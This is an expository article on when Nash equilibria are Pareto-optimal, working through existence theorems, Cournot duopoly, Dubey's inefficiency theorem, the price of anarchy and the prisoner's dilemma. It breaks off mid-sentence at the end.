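# When Nash equilibria are Pareto-optimal: concave payoffs, convex constraints and mixed strategies

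## The question and the terms it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result also depends on what other people do. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. Economists use a different concept, Pareto optimality, to judge whether an outcome is good. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. A Nash equilibrium is stable, but it can still be very wasteful by this standard.

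Theorems from the early 1950s guarantee that a game has a Nash equilibrium whenever the payoffs are concave and the sets of choices are convex and compact. These conditions do not make the equilibrium Pareto-optimal, although some published work has claimed that they do. The inefficiency usually comes from an externality, the effect of one player's strategy on another player's payoff. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2018) contrast the "general prevalence of inefficient equilibria" where externalities are present with a special class of games in which each player's payoff depends on their own action and on the payoffs of the others. If that mutual dependence always has a single, bounded solution, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. Efficiency can therefore be guaranteed for whole classes of games, but only with assumptions that the existence theorems do not contain.

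### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of strategies and a payoff function. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player, and each player's payoff function assigns a number to every profile. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, use driving as an example. The strategies are "left" and "right", and everybody driving on the right is an equilibrium because a driver who switched alone could crash.

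In symbols, write xᵢ for player i's strategy, x₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The profile x* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy xᵢ open to that player,

uᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*).

The inequality compares x* only with profiles that differ from it in one player's strategy. It does not cover changes that two players would have to make together, which are often the changes that would help both.

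The strategies on a player's original list are called pure. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over them, and each player draws from theirs independently of the other players. Expected payoff is then the average payoff, with each pure profile counted according to its probability. Blume, in *Nash Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes, gives a small game that shows how this works. Two players each choose A or B. If both choose A they get 2 each, if both choose B they get 1 each, and if they choose differently they get nothing. Suppose the players choose A with probabilities p and q. Each then expects

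2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This game has three equilibria. In the first, both players choose A. In the second, both choose B, and a player who switched to A alone would get 0 instead of 1. In the third, each player chooses A with probability 1/3. The first player's expected payoff equals (1 − q) + p(3q − 1). At q = 1/3 the term containing p vanishes, so every value of p, including 1/3, gives the same payoff. By symmetry, the same holds for the other player. Each player's expected payoff is then 2/3, which is less than in either pure equilibrium.

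### Pareto optimality, strong and weak

A profile is Pareto-optimal if no feasible profile gives some player more and no player less. It is weakly Pareto-optimal if no feasible profile gives every player strictly more. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) defines the same two properties as strict and weak Pareto efficiency. In Blume's game, both players choosing B is an equilibrium, but it is not even weakly Pareto-optimal, because both choosing A would double each player's payoff.

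*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) includes, among the short examples after its main theorems, a game in which Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality diverge about as much as they can. The first player chooses a or b, the second chooses α or β, and the table gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **b** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each player's payoff depends only on what the other does, so neither can gain by changing strategy. Every pair of mixed strategies is therefore an equilibrium, as Nash notes. One such equilibrium is (b, β), where both players get 0, although both would get 1 at (a, α).

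The profile (a, β) shows why the weak definition needs separate treatment. It gives the first player 0 and the second player 1, the highest payoff in the table. No profile can therefore give both players strictly more, so (a, β) is weakly Pareto-optimal. But moving to (a, α) would raise the first player's payoff to 1 without lowering the second's, so (a, β) is not Pareto-optimal.

Some recent results on mixed equilibria establish only weak Pareto optimality. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) proves that an equilibrium with a certain stability property is weakly Pareto-optimal among nearby profiles. The proof uses payoffs with the part that a player's own strategy cannot change removed. In Nash's example that part is the whole payoff, so a theorem of this kind does not rule out the waste at (b, β).

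### Weighted sums of payoffs

One way to find a Pareto-optimal profile is to add the payoffs up. Choose a non-negative weight λᵢ for each player, not all of them zero, and look for the profile that makes

λ₁u₁(x) + λ₂u₂(x) + … + λₙuₙ(x)

as large as possible. A profile that does this is a social optimum for those weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives a reason for taking such sums seriously, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose somebody wants a single compromise utility function over mixed profiles, and wants it to respect every case in which one profile is at least as good as another for all the players. A version of Harsanyi's theorem then makes the compromise a weighted sum of the players' utilities. The theorem leaves the choice of weights open, and it is a real choice, because it depends on the scale of each player's payoffs: multiplying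 all of one player's payoff numbers by two has the same effect on the sum as doubling that player's weight.

If all the weights are positive, a profile x that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal. If some feasible profile y gave one player more than x does and no player less, one term of the sum would be larger at y and none would be smaller, so x would not be a maximiser. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) uses this argument, with equal weights, for people who divide a risk among themselves.

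The argument requires positive weights, but not concave payoffs or convex sets. If Nash's first player has weight 0 and the second has weight 1, the weighted sum is the second player's payoff, which is highest at (a, β). As the table showed, (a, β) is only weakly Pareto-optimal. The converse, that every Pareto optimum maximises some weighted sum, does depend on convexity, and a problem of dividing goods between two people is a natural setting for studying it.

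### Convex, compact, concave

The existence theorems use a handful of terms from geometry.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. A solid disc is convex, but a ring is not, since a line across the hole leaves the ring. The mixed strategies over two pure strategies form a line segment, with p running from 0 to 1, and those over three form a solid triangle. Both sets are convex, but the set containing only the two pure strategies is not, because it leaves out the points between them.

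A set in ordinary finite-dimensional space is compact if it is bounded and contains its boundary. The set of numbers from 0 to 1, including both endpoints, is compact. If 1 is excluded, a player who prefers larger numbers has no best choice, because there is always a larger number still below 1.

A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line joining two points on it. A dome has this shape. A flat or sloping straight line also counts as concave, which will matter a good deal below. The formula is

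f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y) for every t between 0 and 1.

Quasi-concavity is a weaker requirement than concavity. The value at a point between x and y only has to be at least as large as the smaller of f(x) and f(y). A bell curve meets this requirement, even though its tails are convex and so break the rule for concave functions. A curve with two separate humps fails it. Quasi-concavity ensures that a player's best replies to any given choices by the others form a convex set, with no gaps in it, and the standard existence proofs need that.

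Own-strategy concavity means that each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy when the others' strategies are fixed. Joint concavity, a much stronger condition, means that the payoff is concave in the whole strategy profile. For example, if one player chooses x and the other chooses y, both between 0 and 1, the payoff xy is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so it is concave in each separately. But it is not jointly concave. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the payoff rises from 0 to 1, so joint concavity would require it to be at least 1/2 at the midpoint, where it is only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

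Writers who say that "payoffs are concave" nearly always mean concave in each player's own strategy, because equilibrium theory needs no more than that. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) calls this playerwise concavity and describes it as a common assumption for proving that equilibria exist. Confusing it with joint concavity can easily lead to mistakes about efficiency, since methods that maximise a sum of payoffs often rely on joint concavity. Even joint concavity does not make every equilibrium Pareto-optimal. In Nash's example, each player's expected payoff is the probability that the other player picks the first strategy. This payoff is linear in the whole profile, and therefore jointly concave, but the inefficient profile (b, β) is still an equilibrium.

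### Three existence theorems

Every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nash proved this in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. His 1951 paper gave a new proof using Brouwer's older fixed-point theorem.

**Pure equilibria.** A game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies if it has finitely many players, each player's strategy set is non-empty, convex and compact, and each player's payoff is continuous in the whole strategy profile and quasi-concave in that player's own strategy. This result is named after Gérard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan, who all published in 1952. Dasgupta and Maskin explain that Debreu's version also covers games in which the strategies available to one player depend on what the others do.

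**Mixed equilibria with infinitely many strategies.** Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that a game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies if it has finitely many players, each strategy set is non-empty and compact, and each payoff is continuous. The pure strategy sets need not be convex and the payoffs need not be quasi-concave, because mixing supplies both properties.

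The pure-strategy theorem fails without continuity. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, recounts an example by Maurice Sion. Two players each choose a number from 0 to 1, and what one wins the other loses. The first player wins 1 by choosing 0 when the second player's number is at most 1/2, or by choosing 1 when it is above 1/2. Otherwise the first player gets 0. The strategy sets are convex and compact, and the payoffs are quasi-concave in each player's own strategy. But the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, because the first player can always win by responding to the second player's number, and the second can always prevent the win by responding to the first's.

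Nash's theorem for finite games is a special case of the theorem on pure equilibria. Treat each mixed strategy as a single choice in a new, larger game. The set of these choices is a segment, a triangle or a higher-dimensional relative of a triangle, and is therefore convex and compact. Player i's expected payoff in the new game is

Uᵢ(pᵢ, p₋ᵢ) = Σ pᵢ(s) Uᵢ(s, p₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over player i's own pure strategies s, and pᵢ(s) is the probability of choosing s. Fix what the others do, and the numbers Uᵢ(s, p₋ᵢ) are constants. The payoff is then linear in player i's own probabilities, so it is concave and therefore quasi-concave in them. It is also continuous. All the conditions hold, and a pure equilibrium of the new game is a mixed equilibrium of the old one.

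The same observation makes small finite games useful for testing general claims. Once the players can mix, a two-by-two table is a game with own-strategy concave payoffs and convex, compact strategy sets. J. B. Rosen introduced the term "concave game" in 1965, and *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) describes Nash's games as the special case in which the strategies are lotteries. Any theorem about all concave games must therefore hold for every such table, and a single counterexample among them refutes it. Mixing does not guarantee joint concavity, however. The expected payoff in Blume's two-by-two game is 3pq − p − q + 1, and the pq term, like xy, is not jointly concave.

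There is also a general reason why conditions of this kind cannot guarantee Pareto optimality. In any game that satisfies the pure-strategy theorem, adding a continuous function hᵢ(x₋ᵢ) of the other players' strategies to player i's payoff leaves the equilibria unchanged, because the term appears on both sides of the inequality that defines equilibrium and cancels. The payoff also remains concave in player i's own strategy, since the added term does not depend on it. But the term can be arbitrarily large, and it can reverse player i's ranking of profiles. Nash's example results from adding such a term for each player to payoffs that are zero everywhere. The existence conditions restrict how a player's payoff varies with their own strategy, but apart from continuity they do not restrict how it varies with everyone else's, which is how externalities arise.

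### What "a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists" can mean

The phrase can mean that there is an equilibrium that no feasible profile dominates (the wide reading), or only that there is an equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates (the narrow reading). One profile dominates another if it gives some player more and no player less.

Another of Blume's games shows the difference between them. It gives each player in the earlier coordination game a third strategy, C. When both players choose the same strategy, each gets 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. When one chooses A and the other C, the player who chose A gets 4 and the other gets nothing. In every other combination, both players get nothing.

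Neither player uses C in equilibrium. If the opponent chooses A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, then A yields 2a + 4c and C yields 3c. A is therefore better than C unless the opponent is certain to play B, in which case the best reply is B. So the equilibria are the three from the smaller game, with payoffs of 2, 1 and 2/3 to each player. Both players choosing A is the best of these for both, so it is Pareto-optimal on the narrow reading, which compares equilibria only with each other. No equilibrium is Pareto-optimal on the wide reading, because each player would get 3 if both chose C.

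Existence is easy to prove under the narrow reading. When payoffs are continuous, the limit of a sequence of equilibria is again an equilibrium, so under the conditions of any of the three theorems the set of equilibria is compact and non-empty. Some equilibrium therefore has the largest total payoff of all equilibria. The two-line argument about weighted sums, with "equilibrium" in place of "feasible profile", then shows that no other equilibrium dominates it. No similarly short argument proves existence under the wide reading.

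The literature has not always distinguished the two readings. Zhukovskiy and Kudryavtsev (2016), in *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium*, use the narrow one, stating in their abstract that they consider equilibria that are Pareto-optimal with respect to the remaining equilibria. The same work had appeared a year earlier in a Russian journal as *Pareto-equilibrium strategy profile* (Zhukovskiy and Kudryavtsev, 2015). Its English abstract omits the qualification and claims a proof that Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria exist in mixed strategies for compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs. Read literally, that claim is false, and Blume's three-by-three game is a counterexample. Mamedov (1990), in *The Pareto-optimality of Nash equilibrium in dynamic controlled systems with conflict*, had already distinguished the two readings and looked for extra conditions under which an equilibrium that is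 unimprovable within the set of equilibria is also unimprovable among all profiles. Such conditions are needed because the first property does not imply the second. The plain term "Pareto-optimal" is best kept for the wide reading.

Even on the wide reading, Pareto optimality counts only the players' payoffs. Two firms that agree to keep their prices high may reach a profile that is Pareto-optimal for the two of them but harms their customers, whose losses appear in neither firm's payoff. The same can happen when the players are language models and the people affected are groups with differing opinions. *LLM Active Alignment* (2026) describes equilibria in which every model ignores the views of certain groups. To include such people, one has to add their payoffs to the comparison and check again whether a profile that was Pareto-optimal for the players alone is still Pareto-optimal.

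## Two competing firms: a concave game with an inefficient equilibrium

In 1838 the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed competition between firms that make the same product and choose how much of it to produce. With two firms, the game is a Cournot duopoly. Write q₁ and q₂ for the two outputs, each of which can be anything from 0 to 12. Everything sells at the same price, 12 − q₁ − q₂, and production costs nothing, so the profits are

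u₁ = q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) and u₂ = q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂).

If the firms produce more than 12 in total, the price is negative, as when a producer has to pay someone to take away a surplus.

For a fixed q₂, firm 1's profit is a parabola in q₁ that opens downwards. Its derivative is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂ and its second derivative is −2, so it is strictly concave: the graph lies strictly above the straight line between any two of its points. The peak is where the derivative is zero, at q₁ = 6 − q₂/2, and this is firm 1's best reply. Firm 2's best reply is 6 − q₁/2. Both equations hold at an equilibrium, and their only solution is q₁ = q₂ = 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16. (Rosen's general condition for a unique equilibrium also covers this game.)

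If each firm made 3 instead, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18. The equilibrium is therefore not even weakly Pareto-optimal. Total profit is Q(12 − Q), where Q = q₁ + q₂ is total output, and it reaches its maximum of 36 at Q = 6. Every division of an output of 6 between the firms, including (3, 3), therefore maximises the equally weighted sum of profits and is Pareto-optimal. Both firms prefer such a division to the equilibrium if each makes more than 8/3. But no such division is an equilibrium. If one firm makes 3, for example, the other does best by making 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and leaves the first with 13.5.

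### Why an equilibrium exists

The duopoly meets the conditions of the pure-strategy theorem and is simple enough that we can check each step of the proof by hand. Weibull's *Lecture 2* (2015), a set of slides from a game theory course, outlines the proof and applies it to Cournot competition. Narahari's *Existence of Nash Equilibrium* (2012) fills in the steps.

For each profile x, let Bᵢ(x) be the set of player i's best replies to the others' strategies in x, and let B(x) be the set of profiles in which every player uses one of these best replies. A Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of B, meaning a profile x with x ∈ B(x). Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists if the set of profiles is non-empty, convex and compact, every B(x) is non-empty and convex, and B has a closed graph. The third step below explains the closed-graph condition, which is about limits.

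Each player always has at least one best reply. Each payoff is continuous and each strategy set is non-empty and compact, and a continuous function on such a set reaches a maximum.

**Best replies form a convex set.** Let M be the highest payoff that player i can get against x₋ᵢ. If two strategies both yield M, quasi-concavity means that any strategy between them yields at least M. Since M is the maximum, that strategy yields exactly M and is also a best reply.

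**The graph is closed.** Take a sequence of profiles xᵏ that converges to x. For each of them take a best reply yᵢᵏ of player i, and suppose that these converge to yᵢ. For every strategy z and every k,

uᵢ(yᵢᵏ, x₋ᵢᵏ) ≥ uᵢ(z, x₋ᵢᵏ).

Both sides converge because the payoff is continuous, and the inequality still holds in the limit. So yᵢ is a best reply to x.

B inherits all three properties from the players' separate sets, and Kakutani's theorem supplies the fixed point.

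In the duopoly, each firm has exactly one best reply to any output of the other, so B is an ordinary continuous function that takes (q₁, q₂) to (6 − q₂/2, 6 − q₁/2), and Brouwer's simpler theorem would be enough. Applying B repeatedly also leads to the equilibrium. Starting from (0, 0), the firms go to (6, 6), (3, 3), (4.5, 4.5) and (3.75, 3.75), and each step halves their distance from (4, 4). They don't stay at the better profile (3, 3) because each firm's best reply to 3 is 4.5.

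A small change to the game shows why the general proof works with sets. Suppose the price cannot fall below zero. If firm 2 makes 12, firm 1 earns nothing whatever it does, so every output from 0 to 12 is a best reply. For any q₂ just below 12, the only best reply is a number close to 0. The set of best replies therefore grows abruptly at q₂ = 12, but its graph is still closed, because the replies converge to 0 and 0 belongs to the larger set. Firm 1's profit is no longer always concave in its own output, since it falls to zero and then stays flat, but it is still quasi-concave, so the theorem still applies. The game now has a second equilibrium at (12, 12), where the price is zero.

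With other demand and cost curves, quasi-concavity can fail. In Weibull's general version of the game, demand and costs are continuous, and each firm has an output so large that the firm would lose money whatever the others did, so that output can serve as the upper limit of its strategy set. These assumptions satisfy all the conditions except quasi-concavity, which Weibull has to assume separately.

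### What goes wrong without each condition

Without compactness, a player may have no best reply. This happens in the duopoly if each firm can produce any amount strictly below 4, because the derivative of firm 1's profit with respect to its own output, 12 − 2q₁ − q₂, is then positive at every profile.

An equilibrium can also fail to exist when strategy sets are unbounded. *Concave Pro-rata Games* (Johnson, Diamandis and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which players put money into a pool, which pays out a concave function f of the total, and divide the payout in proportion to their contributions. The duopoly has this form, with outputs as contributions and f(Q) = Q(12 − Q). If instead f(Q) = √Q and contributions have no upper limit, every player can always earn more by contributing more, so there is no equilibrium.

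Convex strategy sets matter even when the payoffs are simple. Suppose the first player chooses x and the second chooses y, each either −1 or 1, and their payoffs are xy and −xy. The second player gains by switching when the numbers match, and the first gains by switching when they differ, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. If the players can also choose any number between −1 and 1, (0, 0) is an equilibrium.

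A game in which two players each choose a point from 0 to 1 shows why quasi-concavity is needed. The first player's payoff is the distance between the points, and the second player's is minus that distance. The second player always wants to copy the first, who then wants to move away. When the second player is at 1/2, the first player's only best replies are 0 and 1, which do not form a convex set. Narahari's example of failed quasi-concavity puts the same game on a circle, which is not a convex set, so it violates two conditions at once.

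Sion's game, in the previous section, lacks continuity, so the third step of the proof fails. Best replies always exist in this game and form convex sets. But the first player's best reply is 1 when the second player's number is just above 1/2 and 0 when it is exactly 1/2, so the graph of best replies is missing a limit point.

### Why neither firm randomises

Mixed strategies do not help the two firms. Suppose that firm 1 picks its output at random, with mean m and variance v, and that firm 2 independently picks an output with mean k. Firm 1's expected profit is

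m(12 − m − k) − v.

Firm 1 could produce m every time and earn v more. For example, if both firms average 4, a firm that tosses a coin to choose between 3 and 5 earns 15 on average instead of 16.

Johnson and colleagues give a general argument that every equilibrium is pure when each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own strategy, whatever the others choose. If the others mix, a player's expected payoff is an average of strictly concave functions, so it is also strictly concave. It cannot have two maxima, because the point halfway between them would give a higher payoff than either. The player therefore has at most one best reply to any mixed strategies of the others, and that reply is pure. Concavity alone is not enough, because the linear payoffs of a mixed finite game allow ties, and players may then be willing to randomise.

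The firms could also randomise together, with a mediator linking their choices. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) examines when this adds no new outcome, and cites the result that a game with a strictly concave potential has a unique correlated equilibrium. A potential is a single function that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who deviates. The duopoly has the strictly concave potential 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂, so in its only correlated equilibrium the mediator always recommends (4, 4).

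A coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less, because players must decide whether to follow the mediator before they see the recommendation. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg list linear Cournot games with strictly convex costs among those where this equilibrium is unique as well. Without costs it is not quite unique. A mediator could toss a coin between (3, 5) and (5, 3), and neither firm would gain by opting out. But each would still earn 16 on average, and no scheme of this kind can raise total profit above 32. Each firm has to earn at least what it would get by always making 4, which is 4(8 − qⱼ) when the other makes qⱼ. Adding the two conditions and taking averages gives

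E[Q(12 − Q)] ≥ 64 − 4E[Q], which is the same as E[(Q − 8)²] ≤ 0,

so total output must always be 8. It takes an intermediary that can punish to hold the firms at (3, 3). If the loyal firm responds to a defection by making 12, the defector earns nothing at best.

### Why the equilibrium is inefficient

Derivatives locate the waste precisely. Suppose that an interior profile, one where neither firm is at the end of its range, maximises λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂. Then the derivative of this sum is zero with respect to each firm's output:

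λ₁ ∂u₁/∂q₁ + λ₂ ∂u₂/∂q₁ = 0,
λ₁ ∂u₁/∂q₂ + λ₂ ∂u₂/∂q₂ = 0.

At an interior equilibrium each firm's own derivative, ∂u₁/∂q₁ or ∂u₂/∂q₂, is zero, so only the externalities remain in the equations. An extra unit of firm 1's output lowers the price firm 2 gets for each unit by 1, so ∂u₂/∂q₁ = −q₂, which is −4 at the equilibrium. By symmetry ∂u₁/∂q₂ is also −4. The equations become −4λ₂ = 0 and −4λ₁ = 0, so neither weight can be positive.

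The failure of the equations also shows how to improve matters. If both firms cut output from 4 to 4 − ε, each earns

(4 − ε)(4 + 2ε) = 16 + 4ε − 2ε².

A small cut of ε by one firm barely lowers its own profit, because that profit is flat at the top of the parabola, but it raises its rival's profit by about 4ε. When both firms cut by ε = 1, they reach the profile (3, 3), where each earns 18.

The test applies to any number of players with differentiable payoffs. At an interior Pareto optimum, there must be non-negative weights, not all zero, for which the weighted sum of payoffs has zero derivative in every direction. If no such weights exist, some small change in strategies raises every player's payoff. This result does not require concavity. At an interior equilibrium, the condition is that the weighted externalities of each player's strategy on the other players sum to zero. With two players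 who each choose a single number, at least one of the externalities must be zero. With three or more players, harm to one player can offset benefit to another.

Passing the test does not prove that a profile is Pareto-optimal, because a profile that minimises a weighted sum of payoffs also passes. The test in this form also does not apply to payoffs with kinks or to profiles at the edge of a strategy set. Bao, Mordukhovich and Nam (2024), in *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis*, write the equilibrium condition in a form that covers edges, where a player's derivative can be nonzero as long as no permitted move increases that player's payoff.

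Suppose each firm can make at most 2. The equilibrium is (2, 2), with a price of 8 and a profit of 16 each. Each firm's own derivative is 12 − 4 − 2 = 6, so both would like to expand but cannot. Total profit is also highest at (2, 2), because it rises with total output up to 6 and the firms can make only 4 between them. The equilibrium is Pareto-optimal even though the externalities are not zero, because each firm's own derivative of 6 outweighs the externality of −2.

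A charge on output can correct the incentives in the original game. At (3, 3) the externality is −3, so suppose each firm pays 3 per unit it makes. Firm 1's derivative becomes 9 − 2q₁ − q₂, and (3, 3) is the new equilibrium. If each firm then receives what its rival paid, both end up with the full 18. A firm's refund depends only on its rival's output, so it does not affect the firm's own choice.

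*Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information* (Smith, Dong and Yang, 2025) proposes building prices of this sort into the payoffs of wireless devices and other decentralised systems, so that each participant's first-order condition matches a planner's. But the proof of its first theorem leaves out the externality. It equates the change in total welfare with the change in the moving participant's own payoff, although in the paper's model each participant's signal quality depends on everyone's transmission power. In the duopoly, the same step would equate the derivative of total profit with that of u₁, but at (4, 4) the derivative of total profit is −4 and that of u₁ is 0.

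### Dubey's theorem on smooth games

The duopoly is typical of games with smooth payoffs. Dubey (1986), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, proved that their equilibria are generically inefficient. In the version in Dubey's 1983 working paper, there are two or more players, each strategy set is a simplex (a segment, a triangle or a higher-dimensional relative), and the payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. The conclusions hold for an open and dense set of such games. Dense means that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs turns any smooth game into one of them, and open means that sufficiently small further changes keep it there. The changes have to be small in the payoffs' first and second derivatives as well as in their values. For every game in this set:

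- there are finitely many Nash equilibria;
- at any Pareto-optimal equilibrium, at least one player is at a vertex of their strategy set;
- at any strong equilibrium, at most one player is not at a vertex.

In Dubey's definition, an equilibrium is strong if no group of players can move together so that at least one of them gains and none of them loses. For a firm with outputs from 0 to 12, the vertices are 0 and 12, so neither firm is at a vertex at (4, 4). If capacity is 2, the vertices are 0 and 2, and both firms are at a vertex when they produce (2, 2).

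The proof works by counting equations. If the players' strategies have r coordinates in total, r derivatives must be zero at an interior equilibrium, which normally leaves only isolated points. Pareto optimality adds at least one more equation, since some weighted combination of the payoffs' derivatives must also be zero. With r + 1 equations and r unknowns, there is no solution except for special payoffs. Dubey also points out that an open set of games has equilibria to which the theorem applies, because small changes to payoffs like those of the duopoly leave them strictly concave.

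The working paper includes a geometric example that Dubey credits to J. D. Rogawski. Two players choose a point in a square with sides of length 1. The first player sets the horizontal coordinate and the second sets the vertical one. Each has an ideal point, here (0.2, 0.2) for the first and (0.8, 0.8) for the second, and each player's payoff is minus the squared distance from it. Each player sets their own coordinate to their ideal value, so the equilibrium is (0.2, 0.8), where both get −0.36. The Pareto-optimal points are those on the line segment between the two ideal points. At its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), both players get −0.18.

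If the players agreed on one of the coordinates, the equilibrium would lie on that line and be Pareto-optimal. But even the slightest disagreement would move it off the line, and in this sense interior Pareto-optimal equilibria are exceptional.

The duopoly's payoffs are not jointly concave. Firm 1 earns 0 at (0, 8) and 32 at (4, 0), so joint concavity would require it to earn at least 16 at the midpoint, (2, 4), but it earns only 12. Even joint concavity would not guarantee efficiency, as Nash's example showed. In Rogawski's game, both payoffs are strictly concave in the whole profile, and the equilibrium is still inefficient.

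For finite games with mixed strategies, the vertices are the pure strategies. Dubey shows that in an open and dense set of these games, at least one player uses a pure strategy in any Pareto-optimal equilibrium, and every player does in a strong equilibrium. *Inefficiency of smooth market mechanisms* extends the inefficiency result to markets with finitely many traders, where a smooth rule turns their strategies into trades. None of these results measures the size of the loss, and a generic equilibrium may lie just outside the Pareto-optimal set.

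### How large the loss is

The loss in the duopoly is moderate, since the firms earn a total of 32 at the equilibrium and could earn 36. The loss grows with the number of firms. With n firms, each firm's first-order condition gives an output of 12/(n + 1), so the price is also 12/(n + 1) and total profit is 144n/(n + 1)². The highest possible total is still 36, because n firms could share an output of 6.

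The price of anarchy is the standard measure of such losses. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) defines it for games where players bear costs, as the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For games with payoffs, the natural counterpart is the highest possible total payoff divided by the total payoff at the worst equilibrium. This ratio is 1 when there is no loss, and it equals (n + 1)²/(4n) in the Cournot game with n firms.

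| Firms | Total output | Total profit | Price of anarchy | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 1 | 54 |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 1.13 | 64 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 1.33 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 1.8 | 70 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 3.27 | 71.5 |

For large n the price of anarchy is close to n/4. Johnson and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to n in all their pool games, provided that f is positive for some contributions and returns to zero for larger ones. They also show that the equilibrium total is the Q that maximises Qⁿ⁻¹f(Q). With one player this expression is f(Q), but each additional player multiplies it by Q, which pulls the total further above the best level. Tsitsiklis and Xu (2017), in *Profit loss in Cournot oligopolies*, give a lower bound on total profit for more general demand curves. The bound depends on the shape of the curve and the number of suppliers, and it is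 tight when price falls linearly with output.

Roughgarden's bound works without solving for an equilibrium. Let W(x) be the total payoff at x, and let x* be a profile where the total is highest. Suppose that there are numbers a and b, with a > 0 and b > −1, such that for every profile x

Σ uᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ) ≥ a W(x*) − b W(x).

On the left, each player in turn switches alone to their part of x*, and the sum adds up what the switching players get. If x is an equilibrium, no such switch pays, so W(x) is at least as large as the left-hand side. Rearranging gives

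W(x) ≥ a/(1 + b) × W(x*).

In the duopoly take x* = (3, 3). The left-hand side is 3(9 − q₂) + 3(9 − q₁) = 54 − 3Q. With a = 3/8 and b = −1/2, the right-hand side is 13.5 + Q(12 − Q)/2. The left minus the right is (Q − 9)²/2, which is never negative, so the inequality holds at every profile. Total profit at any equilibrium is therefore at least 3/4 of 36, or 27. Total profit at the Nash equilibrium is 32, so the bound is not exact. The bound also applies to mixed and coarse correlated equilibria, because an inequality that holds at every profile also holds in expectation.

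For some classes of games, the bound on how inefficient an equilibrium can be does not depend on the number of players. In congestion games, where each player picks a route and the delay on a road is a linear function of the number of players using it, Roughgarden's method shows that total delay at an equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the lowest possible.

The last column of the table adds the customers' gain, Q²/2, to the firms' profits. The total, 12Q − Q²/2, reaches its maximum of 72 at an output of 12. It is 64 at the duopoly equilibrium but only 54 at (3, 3), so the cut in output that helps both firms hurts their customers more than it helps the firms. Additional competitors drive down the firms' profits but bring the total closer to its maximum. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *Efficiency Loss in Cournot Games*, show that the loss of total surplus can be arbitrarily high in Cournot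 games in general. With straight-line demand and convex costs, however, an equilibrium always achieves at least two-thirds of the maximum.

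## The prisoner's dilemma and a theorem it refutes

The prisoner's dilemma is a simpler concave game than the duopoly, and its equilibrium is also inefficient. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the traditional story, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or testify against the other (defect). The table gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

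| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p and q be the probabilities with which the first and second player cooperate. Player 1's expected payoff is

u₁ = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p − pq,

and by symmetry u₂ = 1 + 4p − q − pq.

Like every two-by-two game with mixed strategies, this one has convex, compact strategy sets and payoffs that are concave in each player's own strategy. For a fixed q, u₁ is a straight line in p with slope −(1 + q). The slope is negative for every q, so p = 0 is always player 1's only best reply. The same holds for player 2, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is not even weakly Pareto-optimal, because each player gets 1 and would get 3 if both cooperated.

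Like Blume's three-by-three game, the prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample to the broad reading of the claim that such games always have a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. The argument works for any payoffs where defecting gives a player more whatever the other player does, and both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. These inequalities are strict, so they still hold after any small enough change in the payoffs.

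The equilibrium is at a corner of the set of profiles, like the Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the duopoly with a capacity of 2. There, each firm's own gain from expanding outweighed the harm to its rival. Here the externality is the larger of the two. Starting from mutual defection, a small increase in p costs player 1 one unit of payoff per unit of p and gives player 2 four. If mutual defection maximised λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂, neither player's move away from the corner could raise the sum, which means that

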